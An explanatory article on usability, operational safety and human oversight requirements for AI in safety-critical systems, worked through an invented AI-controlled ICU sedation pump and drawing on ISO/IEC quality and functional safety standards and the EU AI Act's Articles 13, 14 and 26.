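# Usability and operational safety requirements for AI in safety-critical systems

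## What do usability and operational safety mean in a safety-critical system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or misuse can cause death, injury or serious damage to property or the environment. Examples include railway signalling, infusion pumps, flight controls and the emergency shut-down systems of chemical plants. AI is now used in many of these settings. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023), a review of the research, gives the examples of a radiologist who looks for tumours with AI support and a pilot who uses AI to find a route. In plants and utilities, models can detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert the staff, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency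 (CISA) and eight other government agencies.

The safety of a safety-critical system depends on both the machine and its operator, the person who runs or supervises it. Operational safety is freedom from unacceptable risk while the system is in use, including risk from how people use it. Usability is, roughly, how well those people can do what they need to do with the system where they actually work.

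### An invented example: sedation in intensive care

A hypothetical case illustrates most of the ideas. A patient in intensive care is on a ventilator and needs continuous sedation. An AI controller reads the patient's blood pressure, breathing and brain activity and adjusts the infusion pump's rate every five minutes. It uses a machine-learning model that its maker trained on the records of earlier patients. One nurse supervises the controller, along with two other patients on the same kind of controller. She can see the readings and the current rate, override the controller (replace its rate with her own) or stop the infusion.

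Too much sedative can lower the patient's blood pressure to a harmful level. Too little, or a sudden stop, can leave the patient awake, frightened and pulling at the breathing tube. Designers have to choose what the pump should do if the controller drops out, and every option carries risk.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the example, the sedative is a hazard, and the injury from a collapse in blood pressure is a harm. The patient is in a hazardous situation once the nurse connects the line, because the sedative can then reach them.

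Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In the guide, that probability depends on three things: how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs (such as the pump running at ten times the right rate), and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once it does. Usability affects the third. If the nurse can spot the wrong rate and correct it within a minute, the risk is lower than if she needs ten, even with the same pump and drug. A poor display is therefore a safety problem under the guide's definition of risk.

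IEC (2022), in an overview of its functional safety standard IEC 61508, gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A protective function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers the frequency to about once every 800 years (80 × 10), while the severity remains one death.

Risk does not fall to zero, so engineers use the word "safe" more narrowly than the public does. ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. That level can change, and the ISO/IEC guide calls for reviewing it when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable.

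Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection function working correctly when needed. In an example from the IEC, a valve on a pressure vessel should open in two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent a rupture. *What Is Functional Safety?*, from the automation company Omron, reproduces a second IEC example, in which a thermal sensor that cuts the power before an electric motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the same motor protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything.

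Operational safety is wider than functional safety. Every protective function on the infusion pump could work to specification while the nurse misreads the screen and doubles the dose. The distinction is not perfectly clear, though. Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?*, also IEC text, lists human elements alongside hardware and software as parts that carry out a safety function. If protection against an overdose consists of an alarm and a nurse who answers it, the nurse is part of the safety function, and her workload affects its reliability. In CISA's guidance, "safety" on its own always means functional safety.

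### Usability depends on who, what and where

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals. Efficiency is the resources they use, such as time and effort, relative to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. The context of use includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational environment.

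ISO notes that usability in this sense is an outcome of use, not an attribute of a product. Strictly speaking, a display can be called usable only for particular people, purposes and conditions.

Suppose the maker of the infusion controller tests its screen in a quiet office at eleven in the morning. Twelve experienced nurses each watch one simulated patient. All of them notice a rising dose within seconds, and they like the screen. On the ward at 3 a.m., the nurse is ten hours into her shift and joined the unit last week. She is at another bed with an alarm sounding beside her, too far away to read the small grey number that shows the dose. The display is the same, but the users, tasks and environment are different, so by ISO's definition the usability is different too. The office result gives little reason to expect good usability at night.

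ISO also defines "specified users" broadly, to include people who operate a system, people who rely on its output and people who support it, for instance through maintenance and training. The technician who installs a new software version is therefore a user of the infusion controller, while the patient, who is the one who gets hurt, mostly is not. ISO treats avoidance of harm from use as an outcome in its own right, alongside usability and accessibility (how far people with the widest range of abilities can use a system), and it counts harm to any stakeholder. That separation seems right, because a nurse could work quickly and contentedly with a screen that leads her to accept bad doses. Of the usability measures, only effectiveness would reveal the problem, and only if somebody checked the doses. ISO/IEC 25010 and 25059, the quality models for software and for AI systems, turn outcomes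 like these into characteristics that a buyer can specify.

### Use error, misuse and system failure

A use error is an action, or a failure to act, by a user that leads to a result neither the maker intended nor the user expected. For example, a nurse who means to enter 4.0 might enter 40, or she might not respond to an alarm because she thinks it is coming from the next bed. The user may never find out about the error. ISO prefers the term to "human error" because it does not imply that the user is to blame, since such errors can come from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings.

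Misuse is deliberate use of a system in a way the supplier did not intend. For example, a hospital might use the controller on children although the instructions restrict it to adults, or a ward might give one nurse six patients when the instructions allow three. The ISO/IEC guide requires standards to address reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The guide also does not allow information for users, such as a warning in the manual, to substitute for safe design.

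A system failure is a malfunction, such as a jammed pump motor, a broken sensor wire or a software crash. ISO explicitly excludes malfunctions from its definition of use error.

AI produces cases that fit none of these well. Suppose the controller meets a patient unlike any in its training data and sets too high a rate. The nurse sees the new rate, has no reason to doubt it, and leaves it alone. No component has broken and nobody has strayed from the instructions. Her inaction could count as a use error under the wording of the definition, but the model produced the wrong rate. The label matters because investigators who settle on "use error" will tend to recommend training for nurses, while those who settle on a limit of the model will look at the training data. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association for researchers and designers who study how people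 work with technology, wants developers to carry the liability. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* calls it inappropriate to hold users accountable for an AI system's performance when they often have a limited understanding of what it can do in a given situation. That is a policy position, and it would be hard to apply if a hospital had ignored the instructions.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

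"A human is in charge" can describe three quite different jobs.

An approver must agree before anything happens. The controller proposes a new rate, and the pump does not change until the nurse accepts. In principle this gives her the most control, since no wrong dose can reach the patient without her consent. But the controller makes a proposal every five minutes, which is 144 per patient in a twelve-hour shift and 432 for her three patients. Nobody is likely to examine the four-hundredth as carefully as the first, and any proposal that waits while she is busy delays treatment.

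A supervisor watches a system that acts on its own, and can step in. This is the nurse's job in the example as described. Her control is only as good as her chance of noticing trouble, working out what it is and acting before the harm occurs, and engineers call the extent to which an operator can do this intervenability. HFES would have developers allow for decision time, for the time to carry out the action, and for the extra time that people need to get back into a task after a long spell of passive watching. (How well people watch a machine that is usually right is a question with a large experimental literature of its own.)

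A reviewer looks at the record afterwards. A doctor who reads the night's log at 8 a.m. cannot undo a dose given at 3 a.m., but may see a pattern across forty patients that a nurse at one bedside could not.

A single system can combine the three. The controller might make small changes unprompted, ask for approval of large ones, and log everything for review in the morning. To evaluate a claim about human control, it therefore helps to know which actions the claim covers and whether a person is involved before, during or after them.

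### What machine learning changes for the person in charge

Operators supervised automation long before machine learning. Older automation mostly follows rules that an engineer wrote down, such as the 2.6 bar rule for the valve, and an operator can learn those rules. A machine-learning model derives its rule from examples, which makes several things harder for the operator.

Bach and colleagues note that the output of AI systems is rarely 100% accurate and that the accuracy often changes over a system's life. If the infusion controller were right 99% of the time, about four of the nurse's 432 adjustments in a shift would be wrong, and she could not tell from the percentage which ones. Large language models also vary because their engineers usually build in randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. CISA places these models mainly in an industrial site's business networks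 and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery, so for now this variation probably matters less to someone at a control panel than the error rate.

Errors can also occur without warning. A broken wire often triggers a fault message, whereas a model can produce a wrong dose in exactly the same format as a right one. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, explains that such errors are likely where the training data leave out important cases, and that adding more ordinary cases can pull the model further away from rare but critical conditions. Those are the conditions in which a nurse would most want help. HFES notes that users are often unaware of the problem exactly when the system cannot perform properly. CISA warns of the opposite problem, that false alarms from AI distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further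 mistakes.

IEC cites a study of 34 control system incidents, mostly in chemical plants and machinery, in which the main cause in 44% of cases was a missing or incorrect specification of what the system should do. Machine learning relies less on a written specification and more on data, so gaps in the data would probably cause some of the failures that specification errors cause in conventional systems. This is plausible but not established, because the study is small and covers conventional systems.

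The system's behaviour can also change. The model may stay fixed while its data change, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients, the data no longer resemble the training set, and accuracy falls. Engineers call this drift. The maker may also send out an update, after which the controller no longer behaves as the nurse learned to expect. This is why HFES wants new training with every update. Finally, the model may go on learning in service. The ISO/IEC report on AI warns that its behaviour then moves gradually away from what engineers tested, which weakens the evidence for its safety.

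Finally, the reasons for an output may be unavailable. Suppose the nurse sees the rate go up by a fifth. The controller may have detected early signs that the patient is waking, or a sensor may have come loose. The screen gives no reason, so she has to work it out by checking the patient while two others wait. Not all AI has this problem. According to the ISO/IEC report, a model can be transparent and complete enough to meet functional safety requirements where scientists understand the relationship between the inputs and the result. But people often use machine learning where no such understanding exists.

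The guidance sounds more certain than the evidence justifies about how much each of these matters on a real ward or in a real control room. CISA lists risks without measuring how often they occur. Bach and colleagues searched for empirical studies in safety-critical industries that involved the intended users, with a cut-off of April 2023. They found 481 articles and kept 13.

A sedated patient needs an uninterrupted infusion, but also a nurse who can stop or change it when the controller is wrong. Making the controller harder to interrupt helps prevent mistaken or accidental stops, but it also slows the nurse down when the dose is wrong.

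## How do technical standards turn usability and harm avoidance into requirements for AI?

A hospital buying an infusion controller wants staff to be able to stop it quickly but not by accident. It has to state this as requirements that the maker can build to and a tester can check. ISO and IEC publish two kinds of documents that help. Quality models name properties a buyer can ask for, such as protection against user errors. Functional safety standards cover how reliably a protective function has to work and how much risk it removes.

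### The product quality model

ISO/IEC 25010 is the general quality model for software and other computer products. Its second edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) divides product quality into nine characteristics, each with sub-characteristics. Of these, interaction capability and safety relate most directly to safe use.

The standard now lists interaction capability where the 2011 edition listed usability. Interaction capability is a product's capability to let specified users exchange information with it through an interface to complete a task. A maker cannot deliver usability itself, because it depends on the users and the setting, but can deliver the attributes that make it possible. ISO/IEC therefore call interaction capability a prerequisite for usability. For example, a hospital can use a contract to hold the maker to the size of the dose figure on the screen, but whether a tired nurse at the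 next bed can read it depends on both the maker and the hospital.

One of the sub-characteristics is user error protection, the capability to prevent operation errors. A pump has some user error protection if it asks for confirmation when the nurse types 40 and the rate has been 4.0. But a controller could have excellent user error protection and still do nothing when a nurse leaves a wrong rate from the AI unchanged. Self-descriptiveness is how far a product makes its functions and use obvious without a manual or a colleague's help, which matters to a nurse in her first week on the unit. Inclusivity concerns use by people of different ages, abilities, languages and backgrounds.

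The 2023 edition added safety to the product model, with five sub-characteristics. *ISO 25010*, an online guide to the standard, defines operational constraint as the degree to which a product keeps its operation within safe parameters or states when it meets a hazard. An example would be a fixed limit on the infusion rate that applies whatever the model calculates. Risk identification is the ability to recognise a course of events that could lead to unacceptable risk, such as a blood pressure that has been falling for twenty minutes. Fail safe means that the product enters a safe mode, or returns to a safe condition, when something fails. Hazard warning means alerting people or other controls early enough for them to react. Safe integration means that the product stays safe when connected to other components, such as a new model of pump.

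Operational constraint is probably the most useful of the five for an AI controller. Fail safe works only if something detects the failure, and a model that produces a wrong rate in the usual format gives no sign of one. A ceiling on the rate works even if nobody has realised that the model is wrong, but it does not prevent a rate that is below the ceiling and still too high for the particular patient.

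### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds for AI

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059, extends the model to AI systems. According to ISO/IEC (2023), AI systems need a separate document because they can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results and adapt during operation.

The standard weakens one existing property, functional correctness, which is the degree to which a product gives correct results with the precision needed. It adds a note that AI systems do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances. Because some errors are normal, the error rate has to be measured carefully.

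ISO/IEC defines robustness, a new sub-characteristic of reliability, as how well an AI system maintains its normal level of correctness "under any circumstances", including unfamiliar, biased or invalid inputs, deliberate attacks and outside interference. No test can cover every circumstance, so a buyer needs a list of the ones the system must handle. The definition also sets no minimum level of correctness. Read literally, it means that a controller that gets one in five decisions wrong for every kind of patient is fully robust, so the buyer also needs a separate correctness requirement.

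Transparency is the degree to which relevant people receive appropriate information about the AI system. For ISO/IEC, this information includes the system's functions, training data, design assumptions, performance figures and logs. Most of it describes the system as a whole. The maker of the infusion controller could therefore score well by supplying it, even if the nurse who sees the rate jump by a fifth is not told why.

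A system with more functional adaptability, the ability to learn from new data or earlier results, is not always better. ISO/IEC warn that a system can reinforce its own earlier uncertain decisions and so make bad outcomes more likely. A hospital might reasonably require that a system used at the bedside have no functional adaptability.

### User controllability and intervenability

The other two relevant additions concern human intervention and have nearly the same definition. User controllability is the degree to which a user can "appropriately intervene" in the system's functioning in a timely manner. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in a timely manner "to prevent harm or hazard". Both definitions are unchanged in *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the draft second edition that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated.

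User controllability and intervenability differ in purpose. If the family is visiting and the nurse lowers the rate to make the patient a little more awake, she relies on user controllability. If the rate is far too high and the patient's blood pressure is collapsing, she relies on intervenability, and the patient's condition limits how long she has to act. A menu that takes forty seconds is fine during the visit but may be useless in the emergency. It makes sense to have both terms because a controller can do well on one and badly on the other.

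The draft also defines a "controller", whoever intervenes in the system, as an authorised human or another external agent. Under that wording, a supervisory computer could provide all the user controllability in the system with no person involved, whereas the definition of intervenability does mention an operator.

The draft keeps user controllability under interaction capability, next to operability, which seems right. Its decision to keep intervenability under security, alongside confidentiality and authenticity, is harder to defend, because the definition mentions neither attack nor authorisation. Security is still relevant, since somebody must step in when an attacker has taken over a controller, and the system then has to check who is doing so. But in the first edition, ISO/IEC explained that the key to intervenability is being able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe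 state to a safe one. That is very close to fail safe, with a person in place of the automatic mechanism.

Intervenability is probably listed under security for historical reasons. The first edition of 25059 built on the 2011 version of 25010, whose product model had no safety characteristic, so intervenability could not be listed there. The new draft has a safety column but still lists intervenability under security. The heading has no formal effect, since a hospital can ask for intervenability wherever it is listed, but it could matter in a company that gives each heading to a different team. A security team will naturally want to require a login before anyone can use the stop function, which would improve authenticity but might delay a nurse by fifteen seconds.

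The second edition is not out yet, so the 2023 edition still applies. National standards bodies finished voting on the draft on 12 March 2026, and ISO/IEC lists it as under development. CEN gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date of the European version. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, already refers to a final draft, which suggests some progress since the vote. There may be time to correct an error in the version that went to the vote, where a note about social sustainability is attached to the definition of "control", evidently by a copying mistake.

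### A vocabulary without pass marks

A quality model lists defined terms. A hospital can check its own requirements against the list and notice, for instance, that it left out hazard warning. The hospital and the maker still have to decide how much hazard warning is enough, because none of these documents sets a passing score. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

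A draft revision of the measurement standard ISO/IEC 25023 (ISO/IEC, 2026) gives formulas for product quality. Many take the form X = 1 − A/B, where A is the number of failures and B the number of cases, so a perfect score is 1. The draft sets no required ranges or grades because these depend on the type of product, the integrity level and the users' needs. In one example, an object-recognition function misclassifies 10 of 100 images and so scores 0.9. According to a note, scores above 0.9 generally indicate high accuracy, depending on context. Context matters for the infusion controller, where a score of 0.9 would mean that about 43 of the nurse's 432 adjustments in a shift were wrong.

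TS 25058, the guidance on evaluating AI systems, has no thresholds either, because exact measurements and thresholds vary with the nature of each system (ISO/IEC, 2024). A planned second edition with quality measures for AI is at an early stage.

ISO/IEC 25059 reasonably sets no thresholds, since any that suited a film recommender would be wholly unsuitable for a pump. As a result, two makers can both report an evaluation against the standard after tests of very different severity. Buyers can learn little from such a claim until they have seen the numbers and the test conditions.

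### Three requirements for the infusion controller

A testable requirement needs a number, a condition under which it applies, and a test the system can fail. The figures in the table are invented examples. A manufacturer would derive real ones from a clinical risk analysis.

| Characteristic | Condition | Number | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| User error protection | A nurse types a new rate by hand, wearing gloves | The pump holds every tenfold entry error for a second confirmation, and interrupts no more than 2% of ordinary changes | Testers enter 300 tenfold errors and 300 ordinary changes taken from ward records |
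| Intervenability | One nurse has three simulated patients, at night, with an alarm sounding at another bed, and the controller doubles one patient's rate | The nurse restores a safe rate within 60 seconds in at least 95% of cases | 59 nurses do one trial each, and all 59 succeed |
| Robustness | The blood-pressure signal is noisy, or frozen at its last value | At least 99% of rates are acceptable with clean data, and the share falls by no more than one percentage point with the faulty signal | The tester replays 10,000 decisions from 200 patients outside the training data, and an expert panel has marked the acceptable range for each |

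A fixed rule can easily catch 40 entered instead of 4.0. The first requirement is demanding because it also limits needless interruptions. Without that limit, a maker could pass by requiring nurses to confirm everything, and they would soon confirm without looking.

The intervenability test uses 59 trials because 59 successes in a row give roughly 95% confidence that the true success rate is above 95%. If the true rate were only 95%, the chance of such a run would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%. With only twelve nurses, as in the office test of the screen, there is about a 7% chance (0.8 to the power of 12) that all would succeed even if one nurse in five would normally fail. These calculations also assume independent trials, so ten trials each by six nurses would mostly show how good those six are.

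A single time limit for the whole intervention doesn't separate the nurse's performance from the machine's. If she takes 70 seconds, she and the maker will disagree about whether she or the menu was at fault. ISO/IEC TS 25058 lists four things to check in any control function: correctness, which includes staying in the current state after an invalid instruction; duration; the number of operations the person has to carry out; and reliability when testers deliberately inject faults. The hospital could therefore add that the pump must run at the nurse's rate within two seconds of her confirmation, after no more than two operations, even when the network is down. For details of such tests, TS 25058 refers to TS 8200 (ISO/IEC, 2024), which sets requirements for the controllability of AI systems.

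The robustness requirement replaces "any circumstances" with two named faults. This follows the general approach of TS 25058, in which a tester first defines a bounded domain of normal conditions and then uses rare and abnormal events to find where the system fails. The requirement for 200 patients exists because 10,000 five-minute decisions add up to only about 35 days of treatment, which could come from a dozen people. The robustness requirement still allows up to 2% of rates to be wrong when a signal is faulty, and it does not limit the size of the error. A careful buyer would add a maximum error, which brings back the fixed ceiling on the rate.

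### AI in and around safety functions

Functional safety engineers start from a specific hazardous event, such as an overdose, and assess how reliably something will prevent the harm. IEC 61508 ranks the ways to reduce risk: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, covers guards and protective devices but offers no method for AI in the other two steps, so an AI assistant that advises a nurse on how to respond to an alarm seems to fall outside it.

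Established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it, according to ISO/IEC. These standards control software mistakes largely through the development process, in which engineers write a specification, design to it and test against it. Much of that process does not work for machine learning, because machine learning relies less on a specification.

TR 5469 therefore has a classification scheme that combines what the AI is used for with how well engineers can check it. The usage levels run from A to D:

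- At level A the AI is part of the safety-related system itself. The report separates AI that can make the system's decisions automatically from AI that cannot, such as a diagnostic aid.
- Level B covers AI that engineers use only while they develop the safety-related system.
- At level C the AI is outside the safety-related system but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the system has to act.
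- Level D is for AI that cannot affect the safety function, because the designers have separated the two sufficiently.

The technology classes depend on which methods are available. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify further methods that secure the required properties. No such methods are known for class III. A small, fully analysable model might be in class I, while a large neural network is more likely to be in class II or III.

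The infusion controller's level depends on its design. If a conventional circuit with its own sensor cuts the rate when blood pressure falls too low, the AI is at level C, because its mistakes determine how often the circuit has to act. If the AI decides when to cut the rate, it is the safety function and is at level A, and the maker has to show that it works when needed. The first design is much easier to justify. It resembles one of the measures in the report, a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits.

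A technical report informs engineers but sets no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to set them. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 contains requirements for using AI in and around safety functions, to be applied with the relevant functional safety standards. Part 2 is guidance, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC TS 22440-2*, and Part 3 contains examples. BSI report that a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. It still appears to be in draft. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026, and the text can still change considerably at that stage. Until Part 1 is published, a manufacturer that uses machine learning in a safety function has to argue that the function is safe largely from general principles.

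### How much credit an operator can earn

A nurse who responds to an overdose alarm is part of the protection against the overdose, so the manufacturer can claim that she reduces the risk but must state by how much.

Process-safety engineers, who work on refineries and chemical plants, use layer of protection analysis to list the barriers between an initiating event and an accident and give each barrier a probability of failing when needed. For an operator who responds to an alarm, they commonly assume a failure probability of 0.1, which is a tenfold reduction in risk. This assumption usually requires that the alarm is clear, the operator knows what to do, and there is enough time to do it. The figure is a rule of thumb, not a measurement of any particular control room, let alone a hospital ward.

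Suppose a dangerous overdose begins at a given bed 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The nurse fails to respond to the alarm in one case out of ten. A separate safety function, which cuts the rate, fails in one case out of a hundred. The accident rate is then

0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years at that bed. A maker with 5,000 controllers in service should still expect one such accident every two years.

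The same arithmetic shows why level C matters. If a software update makes overdoses begin once a year instead of once every ten years, the accident rate rises tenfold, to 0.001 a year, even though the nurse and the safety function perform as well as before.

It seems wise for a maker to credit the nurse with only a tenfold reduction, even though the test with 59 successes supports a failure probability below 0.05, which would be a twentyfold reduction. Nurses in a simulation know that something is about to happen, but on the ward they won't expect an overdose that begins once in ten years.

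Multiplying the three numbers is valid only if the failures are independent. The nurse must be no more likely to miss the overdose when the safety function fails, and whatever caused the overdose must not make either of them more likely to fail. This condition is easy to violate with AI. If the controller, the alarm and the safety function all use the same AI estimate of the patient's condition, one error can make all three fail. For example, if the estimate wrongly shows that the patient is waking up, the controller raises the dose, the alarm stays silent and the safety function does not intervene.

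A small share of such cases is enough to ruin the result. Let f be the fraction of overdoses in which the shared estimate disables both barriers. The accident rate becomes

0.1 × [f + (1 − f) × 0.1 × 0.01] a year.

If f is 1%, this gives about 0.0011 a year, eleven times the original figure. If f is 10%, it gives about 0.01, or one accident per bed every hundred years.

If the safety function has its own blood-pressure sensor and a fixed limit, only the alarm depends on the AI. With f at 1%, the wrong estimate silences the alarm in those cases, but the safety function still fails only once in a hundred. The accident rate is then 0.000109 a year, 9% above the original. Halving the number of shared errors without adding the sensor would leave the rate at about six times the original. A second AI model in place of the sensor could also help, but if both models were trained on the same patient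 records, they may well be wrong about the same unusual patient.

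## What does the law require of human oversight?

Unlike the ISO and IEC standards, the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law. For "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many safety-critical systems but not all of them, the Act divides duties between the provider, which places the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 covers human oversight, in which assigned people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. For the infusion controller, the maker is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the nurse is the person the hospital assigns to oversee the system.

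No one has to comply with Article 14 yet, because lawmakers postponed it in July 2026 to dates in 2027 and 2028.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For an infusion pump, the provider could build in a fixed ceiling on the infusion rate and specify that the hospital have a second nurse check the pump every hour.

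The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests ways to meet each item in a non-binding guideline.

The nurse must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. If the controller's training records included very few patients with liver failure, she needs to know that before such a patient arrives, and she could not learn it from an overall accuracy figure.

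The person overseeing the system has to be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. This is a modest requirement, since a nurse can know about automation bias and still accept the four-hundredth output of her shift unchecked. AESIA proposes something more demanding, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In its example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error on a live system could cause a real one.

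The person overseeing the system has to be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. When the rate jumps by a fifth, a screen showing which readings changed would help. The word "available" matters because the tools available for a large neural network may not give her a reliable reason for the change.

She has to be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She can disregard a rate that the controller proposes, or override one that it sets itself with her own. Reversal is harder because she can't take back a drug that is already in the bloodstream. She can only lower the next rate and treat the patient's blood pressure.

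Finally, the nurse has to be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Article 14 does not define a safe state. Abruptly ending sedation is unsafe for a patient on a ventilator, so a button that only cut the infusion would arguably breach the article, even though it stopped the machine at once. The maker therefore has to decide what the pump does after the nurse presses stop.

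Article 14 sets no time limit for human oversight. The ISO/IEC definition of intervenability includes the word "timely", but the Act uses "effectively". The article's only numerical requirement is that two people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification. A maker whose stop function takes forty seconds to reach could therefore claim to comply, and an authority could reply that oversight at that speed is not effective. No court has had to decide such a dispute.

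### Instructions for use and the deployer's duties

The nurse can only know the controller's limits if the maker discloses them. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that can create risks, and the human oversight measures from Article 14. Where relevant, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and information that helps the deployer interpret the output. The instructions are addressed to the deployer, so a hospital could receive excellent instructions that its night nurses never read.

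According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in line with its instructions. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Authority is easy to overlook, and a trained nurse lacks it if she needs a consultant's permission to stop the controller.

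The deployer is free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so the content of the instructions matters a good deal in practice. If the provider writes that one nurse may supervise at most three patients on the controller, a hospital that assigns her six breaches Article 26. If the instructions set no limit, the hospital can argue that staffing is its own decision, and an authority would have to show that supervising six patients left her without the necessary support.

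According to *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), an overview by the law firm Steptoe, deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Suspending a diagnostic aid is simple, but suspending the controller on a ward where twenty patients depend on it requires enough nurses to take over twenty infusions by hand. The input data under the deployer's control must also be relevant, according to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers.

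The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened a more general duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Under the amended wording, they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment does not change Article 26, so the people who oversee a high-risk system will still need to be competent. Article 16 still makes accessibility a provider's duty.

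### Which systems the Act covers

A safety-critical system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses, including AI safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Annex I, which lists product laws, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

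Whether Article 14 applies to a product's AI system depends on which section of Annex I lists the law covering that product. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment. For cars, aircraft, trains and other products under Section B, almost none of the Act applies, so each sector's own rules have to impose the requirements.

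| System | Place in the Act | How Article 14 reaches it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety components in utilities, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure | Annex III | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts, pressure equipment | Annex I, Section A | Directly, unless the Commission limits it | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Annex I, Section B (moved there in 2026) | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
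| Cars, aircraft, trains | Annex I, Section B | Through sector rules that must take it into account | No fixed date |

The infusion controller comes under Section A, assuming that medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 14 may still not apply in full, because the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular requirements for Section A products where the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission could relax the maker's oversight duties but not the hospital's.

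The Omnibus moved machinery out of Section A. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. Those rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, and give a consistent level of protection. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can rely on the AI Act's standards to show that a machine conforms.

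This is a firmer commitment than the one for aircraft. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account", so it can depart from them, and it has no deadline. That may be reasonable, since aviation authorities already certify cockpits in great detail, but it means the AI Act by itself gives no assurance about who can override the AI in an aircraft, or how.

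Article 26 of the AI Act does not apply directly to Section B products, which now include machinery, and it is not on the list of AI Act provisions that the machinery rules must reflect. On this wording, a factory that runs a high-risk AI robot has no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer to it. Workplace safety law will cover some of the same ground in more general terms.

### A narrower "safety component", tested on two systems

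For a waterworks or an electricity grid, whether the law requires human oversight depends almost entirely on whether the AI is a "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its malfunction would endanger them. The European Union also excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

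An AI system that sets the chlorine dose at a water utility is a safety component because its failure can endanger people's health. If a sensor drifts and the system stops dosing, bacteria can reach thousands of homes. The system is still a safety component if the provider sells it as a way to save chemicals, even though that optimisation purpose suggests the exclusion applies.

The same utility uses another system to predict which pumps will soon need new bearings, so that the repair crew can group its visits. If the system misses a worn bearing, the pump stops, a standby pump takes over and the repair costs more. The system is outside the definition, even though it is used in critical infrastructure, because it has no safety purpose and its failure endangers nobody.

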